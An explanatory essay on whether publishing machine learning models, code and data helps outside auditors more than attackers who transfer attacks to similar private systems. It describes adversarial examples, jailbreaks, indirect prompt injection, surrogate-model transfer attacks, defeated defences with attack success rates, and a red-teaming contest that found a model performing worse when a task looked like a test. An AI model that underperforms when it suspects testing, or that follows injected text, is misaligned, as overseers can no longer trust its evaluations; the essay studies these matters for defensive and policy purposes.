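# Publishing machine learning systems for outside scrutiny, and the risk to similar systems in use

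## What is published, what counts as a flaw, and what attackers can know

Developers of machine learning systems, which are programs that learn a task from examples, often publish one or more of a paper, the code, the training data and the finished system. Outsiders can then look for mistakes that the developers missed. Attackers can study the same material, and a weakness they find in a published system is sometimes shared by similar systems, including private ones that people already rely on.

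Suppose a firm publishes an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, for reading road signs. A stranger downloads it and alters a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that no person would notice, but the classifier now labels it a speed limit sign. The stranger then shows the same photograph to a competitor's product, whose workings are private, and gets the same result. The firm has learned of the mistake and can try to correct it. The competitor, which published nothing, does not know that its product makes the same mistake, though the stranger does. The example is invented, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists stop signs misread as speed limit signs among the well-known failures of computer vision.

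The classifier in the story is a model, a large mathematical function that takes in a picture and gives out a label. Most modern models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the developer feeds in examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Early layers may come to respond to edges and deeper ones to whole objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, but no programmer writes those steps. The trained weights are saved in a file, which contains billions of numbers for a large model. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and if anyone may download the file, the model is called open-weight.

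From here on, a public system means one that outsiders can study or rebuild from its published parts. A deployed system is one in real use, and its details may be private.

### What a developer can publish

Publication is a matter of degree, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Intermediate levels include chatbot apps, programming interfaces that let other software send requests, and interfaces that let customers train the model further. At the open end, the developer releases the weights, or the weights together with the data and code. An "open-weight" model is not necessarily "open source"; Meta, for example, released the weights of its Llama models but not the training code, and put conditions on their use.

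A developer can also publish facts about a system without releasing the system itself. The mildest form of this is publishing results, such as accuracy figures, internal tests, and the "model card", a standard document that states a model's purpose and limits. Outsiders can use these to check the developer's claims and design new tests for whatever the old ones left out. A candid card also lists known weaknesses. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives a sample entry for a malware detector that names a way of disguising malware that the detector misses, and adds that the vendor has no plans to fix it. Customers need this information, but it would also help someone writing malware.

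A description of the method lets a competent reader build something similar. For this reason, *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists company research papers as a source for attackers. Companies often train an openly available architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers) on private data, so an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic imitation even without the data. Code removes much of the guesswork from rebuilding a system. Training data lets a critic trace a bias or a privacy leak to its origin, but it also lets an attacker train an imitation on the same examples as the original.

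Releasing a model's weights is the largest step. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what an outside examiner can do with different kinds of access. An examiner who can only send inputs and read outputs has to guess which of a vast number of possible inputs might cause trouble. With the weights, the examiner can calculate which small changes to a given picture push the answer furthest towards a mistake. They can also study the model's internal workings, or train it further to see whether it has dormant harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues found that such methods are more efficient and more reliable at finding unusual failures. The paper is about auditors, but an attacker with the weights can do the same calculation, and a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are released.

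A developer may also publish a system's defences, such as filters on inputs and outputs, training that makes a model more resistant to attack, and the standing instructions given to an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using other software). If these are public, a tester can examine a filter separately from the model behind it, but an attacker can also design an attack to get past it. MITRE added agent configuration files to its catalogue in April 2026 because they show which tools an agent can use and sometimes contain passwords.

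In a discussion of audits, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that, cost aside, stronger access brings an outsider closer to reproducing the whole system from scratch. Such access gives an auditor more certainty, but it also gives an attacker a system to practice on.

### What counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour of a model that falls outside the intent and scope of its design. This is deliberately broader than the security term "vulnerability", which means a weakness that somebody can exploit. A hiring model that marks down one group of applicants for no good reason has a flaw even if no attacker can exploit it.

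The definition also ties a flaw to what the developer promised, so a developer who promises little would have few flaws. Meta published a long card for its Llama 2 model, while the French company Mistral released a base model for others to adapt, with a sparse card. The same bad answer might therefore count as a flaw in Llama 2 but not in Mistral's model. Cattell and colleagues try to fix this problem with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose falls within its scope, whether or not the developer foresaw it.

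Flaws in machine learning systems are usually harder to locate and to fix than software bugs, and both differences matter for publication. If a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, a programmer can usually find the line responsible, rewrite it and check that the problem has gone. When a model misreads a stop sign, no single line is responsible. The mistake comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights help the model read other signs correctly. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or narrow its intended use, and none of these is as clear a remedy as a software patch.

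The other difference is that everyone expects models to make mistakes. A spam filter will let some spam through, and the vendor learns almost nothing from a report of one missed email. Cattell and colleagues think even thousands of missed emails might change little. A simple procedure that gets any message past the filter is more serious. A flaw often shows only as a rate over many trials, so a report of one needs statistical evidence. The exceptions are failures so serious that a developer regards a single occurrence as unacceptable.

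In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards on language models, the systems behind chatbots, around half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same probability *p* of success, regardless of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches one half when *p* is about 0.067. A tester who tried once would then have about a fourteen in fifteen chance of seeing the safeguard hold. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures, but the calculation shows how easily a short test can miss a flaw that a patient attacker will find.

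### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers exploit flaws in several ways, three of which come up often. The first is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, like the photograph of the stop sign. The alteration can be visible and even physical. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who fooled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the sign itself. The idea goes back at least to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two teams independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks, given full access to the model.

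A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user types in) that makes a language model give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is more often the victim in prompt injection, where the attacker places text in a web page, email or document that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues call this the "indirect" form and use "prompt injection" for a broader family of attacks, but here the term means only the indirect form.

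### What the attacker can know

An attacker with full, or "white-box", access has the model's weights and architecture, and perhaps its training data, and can use them to calculate an attack directly. People outside the company don't normally have this access to a private product. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to learn how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker.

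An attacker limited to queries can only send inputs to the deployed system and read its outputs. The attacker changes an image slightly, checks whether the output changes, and repeats. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that is still a lot of unusual traffic from one customer. The owner can defend against this by limiting the number of requests, returning a label without a confidence score, or watching for long runs of suspicious inputs.

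An attacker with a substitute model works differently. The substitute is a model that the attacker can fully inspect and that stands in for the real target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which uses the more common term "surrogate", specifies that the attacker sends the target zero queries while preparing the attack. The formal version, adapted from Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, is short. Let *S* be the substitute, *T* the target, and *x* a picture whose correct label is *y*. The attacker uses *S* to find an altered picture *x′* that satisfies

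‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest change allowed. The attack succeeds if *T*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, that is, if the target mislabels the picture too. *T* plays no part in the search for *x′*. It comes in only at the end, when the attacker delivers the picture. Success at that point is known as transfer.

This attacker matters most to the question of publication. They practice on their own computer, where the target's owner cannot see them, and MITRE notes that such offline preparation is hard to mitigate for that reason. Query limits do little against an attacker who needs to send only one query. Sitawarin and colleagues judge the usual precautions (secret weights, labels without scores, monitoring) inadequate on their own, because a transfer attack can get past them all. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of real computer vision settings, rates query-based attacks as more powerful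 but transfer attacks as stealthier and cheaper.

The attacker still has to get a substitute for the target. One way is to copy the target by querying it. Researchers did roughly this to the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint. They trained an imitation, studied it, and used what they learned to evade the real system. But according to Cattell and colleagues, such a copy takes a very large number of examples with the scores the system gave them, and the remedy was to give out less information. An attacker with a suitable public model doesn't need those queries, which were the only part of the preparation that the target's owner had a chance to notice.

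Specialists disagree about which attacks are most realistic. *SoK* (2023), a survey of pitfalls in evaluating such attacks, mainly distinguishes attackers by whether they interact with the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) treats the attacker who makes no queries to the target as the most realistic kind, and Sitawarin and colleagues expect attacks from public models to become the most common kind against security-sensitive systems. Vassilev and colleagues instead consider attacks through the interfaces that ordinary customers use to be the most practical.

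There is little evidence from real attacks, and some of it points to cruder methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. The Proofpoint evasion was a demonstration by researchers rather than a crime. MITRE rates techniques on a scale from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated" to "Realized". It rates collecting public AI material as "Realized", but using an off-the-shelf model as a substitute as only "Feasible". Substitute models are therefore a concern because publication supplies them, whether or not they are the most common tool today.

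Whether an attack developed on the public model works on the target then depends on how closely the two models resemble each other. The definition in MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* states that an attack that works on substitute models will likely work on the target if the substitutes are "close enough" to it.

### Misuse and exposure

Publishing a model carries two risks that are easy to confuse. One is misuse of the published model itself. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares an open-weight model to a helper you can take home and do whatever you want with. People can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't see how it is used. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions with their safeguards removed.

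The other risk is exposure, in which what outsiders learn from the public system helps them attack somebody else's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions both risks, and notes that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models that would be harder to find through the closed models alone, because their providers control and monitor use. The security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and obtained dangerous answers, which illustrate the misuse risk. The jailbreak would also illustrate exposure if the same approach worked on another company's assistant.

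The subject here is exposure, not misuse. The risk of misuse grows with what a model can do, so a road-sign classifier poses almost none. The risk from exposure grows with how closely other systems resemble the public one and how much depends on them, so the same classifier could be a serious problem. Products built directly on an open-weight model resemble it most closely, and they inherit its flaws. The original developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

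## The case for publishing: outsiders find flaws that developers miss

Developers test a system for the problems they have thought of, with the skills their team has, and they want it to pass. Outsiders bring other skills and usually care less whether it passes. They can also repeat and correct each other's tests. If they publish the results, the people who rely on the system learn about its faults at the same time as its developers.

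Suppose each examiner has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. If fifty examiners work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If all fifty think alike and try the same things, the chance stays close to 5%. Even a company that can hire fifty testers will struggle to find ones who think of things that nobody at the company would.

Supporters of publishing usually base their case on open-source software, whose code anyone may read. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* cites estimates that between 76 and 99 percent of commercial software codebases contain open-source components. It attributes this success less to price than to anyone being able to inspect the code, fix it and then depend on it.

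In July 2026 a group of technology companies applied the same reasoning to AI in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories on the first day (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). CBS News later reported more than 70, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270.

Most of the letter is about cost, competition and American leadership, but part of it is about safety. The signatories write that open models allow "vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams". They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

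The letter gives no example of a flaw that outsiders found in an open model. Many of the signatories have a stake in open models, because they make them or sell the chips and cloud services that run them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that he agreed with much of the economic argument but not with the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted to settle the question by testing models before release. Anthropic sells closed models, so he has a stake too, and his main example, biological weapons, concerns misuse rather than the discovery of flaws. Evidence from particular cases is needed to judge whether outsiders find flaws that developers miss, and whether they need publication to do so.

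### Published defences that failed

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel of a picture would affect the model's error. By 2018 researchers had proposed many defences against attacks that use this gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. The developers of each defence had argued that it would work even against an attacker who knew its whole design.

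Seven of the nine defences had the same weakness. They made the model's gradient useless, for example by randomly altering each picture before classifying it, but left the model's mistakes in place. Standard attacks failed, so the defences looked strong. Athalye and colleagues used attacks that work even when the gradient is missing or misleading, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Four of the defences, when used on their own, had 0% accuracy on pictures altered by the attacks.

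The two defences without this weakness both relied on adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on altered pictures until it labels them correctly. The better known version, by Madry and colleagues, looks for the weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ],

where *x* and *y* are again a picture and its correct label, *δ* is a change within the allowed limit, and ℓ is the model's error. The inner part finds the most damaging small change to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average error (E) on those worst cases. With changes of up to about 3% of a pixel's range, the resulting model still labelled 47% of pictures correctly. That is not an impressive figure, but it was consistent with what its developers had claimed.

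The most useful finding was that seven defences failed for the same reason, which only somebody who could study the work of many separate teams was likely to notice. Private access would probably have been enough for any one defence, because its developers could have shown the design to a consultant, who might have broken it. But a consultant bound to secrecy couldn't have warned the other teams. Athalye and colleagues also released their own rebuilt versions of all nine defences so that others could check the results.

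Seven years later, researchers found much the same problem in language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. But developers in this field commonly test against a fixed list of old attacks, or against automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using several kinds of automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants.

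| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tried |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
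| A hidden check that attackers supposedly don't know about | Data Sentinel | every case tried |
| | MELON | 95% |

The tests differed from one defence to another, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. They contrast more clearly with the results of older tests, which used fixed lists of attacks. In those, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. On a subset of the newer tests, one automated method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This fits the argument from variety, since the competition pooled the ideas of hundreds of people.

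The argument that testers need publication is weaker here than in 2018. Model Armor is a private Google product, and the attack on it used only the filter's verdicts and confidence scores. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the code. Knowing the design added 19 percentage points, and it would help a criminal as much as a tester. How much protection secrecy gives in general is a separate question. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and could perhaps have arranged some of the access privately.

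If access had been private, Nasr and colleagues would have needed permission from many developers, and each would have had to let them announce an embarrassing result. Readers could also see that the old tests were too easy only because the developers had published both their claims and their methods. Nasr and colleagues urge developers to release code and make their defences easy for others to try. They also defend publishing their own attack methods, because they think the greater danger is that companies will deploy defences that only appear to work.

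### A standing test

RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, makes re-examinations like these routine for image classifiers. Developers submit a model, and the organisers run the same four automated attacks on every entry. A public leaderboard lists how many altered pictures each model still gets right, and anyone can download many of the models. If an outsider then finds a stronger attack, the organisers can lower the model's score.

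The entry rules exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models whose answers vary at random, and models that run a separate optimisation for each picture. The rules are based on a 2018 finding by Athalye and colleagues that such features could make a defence look stronger than it was.

If a testing laboratory ran the same attacks on secret models and published only the scores, buyers could roughly compare the models, but outsiders could not repeat the tests or try better attacks. An inflated score might then go uncorrected for years.

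Developers can learn to do well on a fixed test without making their systems any safer. Nasr and colleagues warn of this problem with automated attacks on language models, which they consider less reliable than the standard attacks for images. A chatbot leaderboard modelled on RobustBench would therefore be more likely than the original to give misleading results, at least until automated attackers do as well as people.

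### The audit of LAION-5B

Outsiders can search published training data for problems that are hard to see in a model's answers. LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to images, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material.

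Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, had to search for child abuse images without viewing them. He relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from a file. Child protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can check for matches without opening a picture. Thiel also used similarity searches and automated classifiers to find candidates that were not on the lists, and outside parties then verified many of these.

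According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images. They reported the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and the Canadian centre confirmed them where it could. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008.

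LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023. LAION (2024) thanks Thiel for the work but complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. LAION argues that researchers should tell the organisation responsible first, so that it has time to remove harmful material before others can exploit it.

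The repair took eight months. LAION compared its index with about 16 million hashes from child protection organisations, and again nobody had to open the links. It removed 2,236 links, a number it calls an upper bound because many were probably dead. LAION could do this partly because of earlier outside research. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied how somebody might tamper with such datasets, and LAION responded by computing hashes for the images in its index.

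LAION reissued the dataset in August 2024 with about 5.5 billion entries. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new index and delete the entries that were no longer listed. The comparison does not reveal which links were illegal, because LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time.

Human Rights Watch (2024) then reported that the dataset also included personal photos of Australian and Brazilian children, including 362 Australians. These were private pictures, not abuse images, and Thiel had not been looking for them. LAION confirmed only some of the 399 links it received, but removed all that matched.

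Private access would technically have been enough for the whole audit. Hash matching works just as well on a secret dataset, and LAION now recommends that laboratories obtain the hash lists and do the matching themselves. According to 404 Media, LAION's leaders already knew that abuse material might have got into their data. No one had searched it thoroughly, and because the index was public, Thiel could do so without an invitation. Fortune (2023) noted that Stanford had scanned only LAION's dataset for the report, so other public datasets might contain the same material. Private datasets might too, but outsiders cannot check them.

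Publication also made the damage harder to undo, because copies of the index and models trained on it had spread. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, remained on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it in late August 2024. Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

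### The contest over gpt-oss-20b

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models and invited the public to look for flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reported a prize fund of $500,000. The model could run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so participants did not need a laboratory. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries.

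Much of what is known about the findings comes from the participants. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner describes the closing workshop, where fifteen teams presented. His own findings included ways around the model's refusals, leaks from documents supplied to it, and worse performance when a task looked like a test. The team that MCML celebrated studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about its rules. Holistic AI, a company that finished in the top ten, studied agents. Its *Mind the Gap* (2025) broke the work of an agent system built on gpt-oss-20b into 29 actions to compare the agent's flaws with those of the model alone.

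Durner's favourite entry came from Charles Ye and a teammate, who got the model to treat a stranger's text as its own reasoning about policy. They trained a small classifier on the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, and found that it identified the planted text as the model's own thinking, which helps explain why the method worked. The finding carried over to o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose weights are private.

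*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes experiments on what appears to be the same attack. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time when the model's internal confusion between the two kinds of text was lowest, and 90% when it was highest. A developer could use this measurement to look for the cause of the flaw, whereas a list of successful prompts would mostly help block those prompts.

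Outsiders did not need the weights to find jailbreaks. In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran on 22 anonymous models, participants found 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts. The work on activations did require access to a model's internals. OpenAI could have given that access to a few teams under contract, but it would have had to guess which of the 600 teams to choose.

OpenAI also arranged a private review, in which METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's methods for assessing the risks of gpt-oss before release. OpenAI carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, so private reviewers can influence developers. But OpenAI did not tell METR its risk thresholds. The review and the contest had different purposes, so neither could have replaced the other.

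OpenAI does not appear to have published an overall account of the contest's results, so it is unclear how many entries described something new or how many of the flaws the company has fixed. The result on o4-mini is useful to people who want to attack that model as well as those who want to check it.

### The limits of "many eyes"

A system can be open to inspection for a long time without anyone inspecting the right part of it, despite the open-source saying that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. LAION-5B had been public for well over a year before Thiel's report, and developers were training models on it throughout. Similarly, in ordinary software, the Heartbleed bug went unnoticed for about two years in OpenSSL, an open-source program that protected a large share of the world's web traffic. Each user may assume that somebody else has checked, and checking is slow and usually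 unpaid.

The successes above also concern well-known targets. Nasr and colleagues chose prominent defences, LAION-5B was one of the most popular datasets of its kind, and OpenAI offered half a million dollars to people who would study one model. These cases don't show whether outsiders would find the flaws in an obscure model that a small firm has adapted for, say, sorting medical referrals. A supporter of publishing can fairly answer that the most widely used systems tend to get the most scrutiny.

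But the July letter cites no measurement of how scrutiny is spread across models. The answer also does little to help people who depend on a specialised system with few users, however serious its mistakes.

Finding a flaw does not guarantee a repair either. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot to its jailbreak of Kimi 2.6 and received no reply. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that when everyone can see a flaw, people can also fix it. He adds that businesses must make sure the systems they deploy are secure, so many separate firms have to notice the problem and act on it.

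The comparison with open-source software is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights but not its training data, as most developers of open-weight models do. Nobody can read a file of weights line by line the way a programmer can read source code. LAION complains that other researchers cannot reproduce the training of Llama, Mistral and Gemma because their developers do not disclose the datasets.

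The same limit applies to gpt-oss-20b, despite the thousands of people who examined it. OpenAI says it trained the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, focused on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered out harmful content. Thiel could check LAION's filters against the index itself, but outsiders have to infer what OpenAI's filters missed from the finished model's behaviour.

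## The case for withholding: public details help attack systems built alike

People who study a published system also learn something about systems they have never seen. *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for policymakers by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this point early. It started with a photograph of Healy Hall, on the Georgetown campus. A common image classifier labelled the building a castle with 85.8% confidence, a good guess because it had no label for universities. Lohn then used openly published techniques to make changes that a person would hardly notice, and the classifier became 99.9% confident that the building was a triceratops. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second on a free online service.

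It was this easy because Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier. He compares his position to that of someone who recovers a crashed spy drone and uses it to design camouflage against similar drones. Publishing a model gives anyone such a copy. Lohn adds that an attacker can often manage without one, because other classifiers would have a good chance of mislabelling the altered picture too, even if the attacker knew nothing about them.

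They probably wouldn't call it a triceratops, though. Lohn says that a general error carries over more easily than one the attacker has chosen. In the notation used earlier, a general error requires only *T*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, while a chosen error requires *T*(*x′*) = *t* for one particular wrong label *t*. If a classifier has 1,000 labels, 999 of them would count as a general error and only one as the chosen error.

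How reassuring this is depends on the product. A malware detector has two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", so any error on a harmful file helps the attacker. Someone who wants a face recognition system to mistake them for a particular employee needs a specific error, which Lohn says requires more information about the target.

### The argument step by step

The full case for withholding combines five claims:

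1. Deployed systems share data, designs or base models with public ones.
2. An attacker can practise on the public system without limit and without anyone noticing.
3. The finished attack works on the deployed system, and may need only one delivery.
4. The owner of the deployed system may never hear of the flaw.
5. The developer cannot recall published weights.

Publication exposes other owners only because their deployed systems resemble public ones and attacks carry over between them. The exposure lasts longer because those owners do not know about it and the release cannot be undone.

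There are signs that deployed systems share a lot with public ones, though the overlap is hard to measure because companies have reasons not to publish a list of what they build on. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually take a public base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Cybernews reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open-weight ones, and that nearly six in ten senior executives in a Capgemini survey planned to use more open-weight models. These figures indicate how popular the models are, but not how many of them do work that an attacker would care about.

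Attackers can sometimes learn what a company uses from papers by its employees, a source listed in MITRE's *Search Open Technical Databases*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advises companies to consider what they reveal, even in marketing material and privacy policies. According to its *Machine learning principles*, a company that names its open base model may be more vulnerable as a result, because an attacker can practise on another model built from the same one. The NCSC also says that sharing information benefits the whole field, and that details of many models in use may already be public.

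The claim that attackers can practise without limit needs the least evidence, since it follows from having the model file. The monitoring and query limits that the NCSC recommends for hosted systems do not apply to a copy on someone else's computer. Mindgard's jailbreak of Kimi 2.6 took a week, and CBS News points out that when the weights are public, such work can happen without the developer knowing. Only experiments can show whether the practice helps attackers.

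In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind on language models. Their attacker had a public base model but no contact with the private models that others had fine-tuned from it. Jailbreaks prepared on a private model's own base model carried over to it significantly better than jailbreaks prepared on unrelated models. The attacker did know which base model to use, and the NCSC suggests a company might keep that detail private.

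An attack that carries over can also have many victims. Suppose a flaw in a public model affects one in ten similar products. An attacker who sends the same input once to 200 of them will succeed against about twenty, without needing to know in advance which are vulnerable, and each owner will see only one odd request. This matters most where one success is enough, as with a malicious file that has to get past a filter. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a long project would have to get past its safeguards repeatedly, giving the owner more chances to notice.

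Owners of systems that merely resemble the public one may never hear of flaws that affect them, because nobody has them on a list of customers to notify. Users of ordinary software often don't know that their version is out of date or that a patch exists, even though they know the name of the product. It would take a survey of owners to learn how many never hear of such flaws.

Few dispute that a developer cannot recall weights once they are released, and restricting them to a few people may not prevent a leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and somebody leaked them within about a week. Developers who withhold weights therefore need good security.

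### Why models might differ from open-source software

The case for publishing relies heavily on the record of open-source software. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that record but doubt that it extends to the most capable AI models. They argue that publication tends to help defenders of ordinary software more than attackers, because attackers would probably have found a bug anyway, and programmers can usually fix it completely and send out the fix automatically.

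They expect the balance to shift towards attackers for highly capable models. Attackers can learn things from published weights that they could not easily have discovered otherwise, and repairs are harder at every stage. Flaws are hard to locate, developers may never be able to remove every bias from the training data, and a language model's answers vary at random, which makes it hard to rule out every bad one.

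Users may also have reasons to refuse a fix. A software update normally improves the product for the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability. Seger and colleagues give the example of people who use an image generator to make nude art. They would want to keep the old version, and some of them might prefer not to report its weaknesses. Companies that fine-tune the model for their own products can also bring back flaws that the original developer fixed.

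Seger and colleagues took this position in 2023, and called their conclusion about attackers and defenders tentative because the balance would vary with the model, its use and the parts released. They thought open release had done more good than harm up to then, and wanted developers to withhold only some future models, "at least initially". Developers have since released the weights of far more capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in 2026, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

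They single out highly capable models because their main concern is misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their point about the difficulty of repair also applies to exposure, where it covers simple models such as the road-sign classifier.

The argument is weaker when applied to exposure, because attackers can sometimes find flaws without publication. Nasr and colleagues defeated Google's private filter using only its verdicts and scores. Seger and colleagues also concede that open release helps most with investigating complex and unexpected behaviour, and less with finding simple bugs. Developers may therefore most need outside help with the flaws that are hardest to repair.

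### Anthropic's position in 2026

The arrival of Kimi K3 led US officials to consider restricting Chinese models, and the technology companies responded with their July letter. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign it, according to Axios. Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on July 27, is milder than some coverage of the dispute might suggest. He writes that the company has never called for banning open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

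Amodei's greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, and he says this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights can add to these risks because developers lose control of them. He proposes mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

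Nearly all of this concerns misuse. Amodei's doubt that open weights make safeguards easier to develop is relevant to the search for flaws, but he doesn't argue that attackers could study an open model to find weaknesses in Claude or any other closed product. The tests he proposes would not show whether they could. Testers can examine a single model to see whether it helps people make weapons, but to measure the risk to other companies' products, they would have to develop attacks on that model and then try them on those products, preferably before anyone published the weights.

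Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, was blunter in October, when he told Bloomberg TV that "by definition, there's more risk" with open models (Bergen and Mackenzie, *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*). He based this on Anthropic's efforts to secure its own products and did not mention flaws that open models share with other systems.

This claim is defensible for misuse if it compares two otherwise identical models, since people can modify the open one and run it unobserved. It doesn't follow that every open model is riskier than every closed one. The claim would be wrong for exposure, because an open model exposes almost no one if nobody has built on it and it works unlike anything in use.

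### The commercial interest in secrecy

Anthropic would gain if customers came to see open models as dangerous. Princen, its top sales executive outside the United States, made his remark while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and facing growing competition from open models. In the same interview he urged businesses to keep paying for the most capable models. Amodei denies that he wants to protect American AI companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities.

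The suspicion extends to other companies. Seger and colleagues, who favour withholding some models, say that laboratories restrict access because of concerns about competition as well as misuse.

The Czech news site Centrum.cz points out that having a motive does not make Princen's argument false. Its article *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic* supports the argument by citing OpenAI, which acknowledges in the documentation for its own open models that it cannot revoke access once people have downloaded them. OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate that drawback. The NCSC, which does not sell models, also warns companies about attackers who practise on a public system related to their own.

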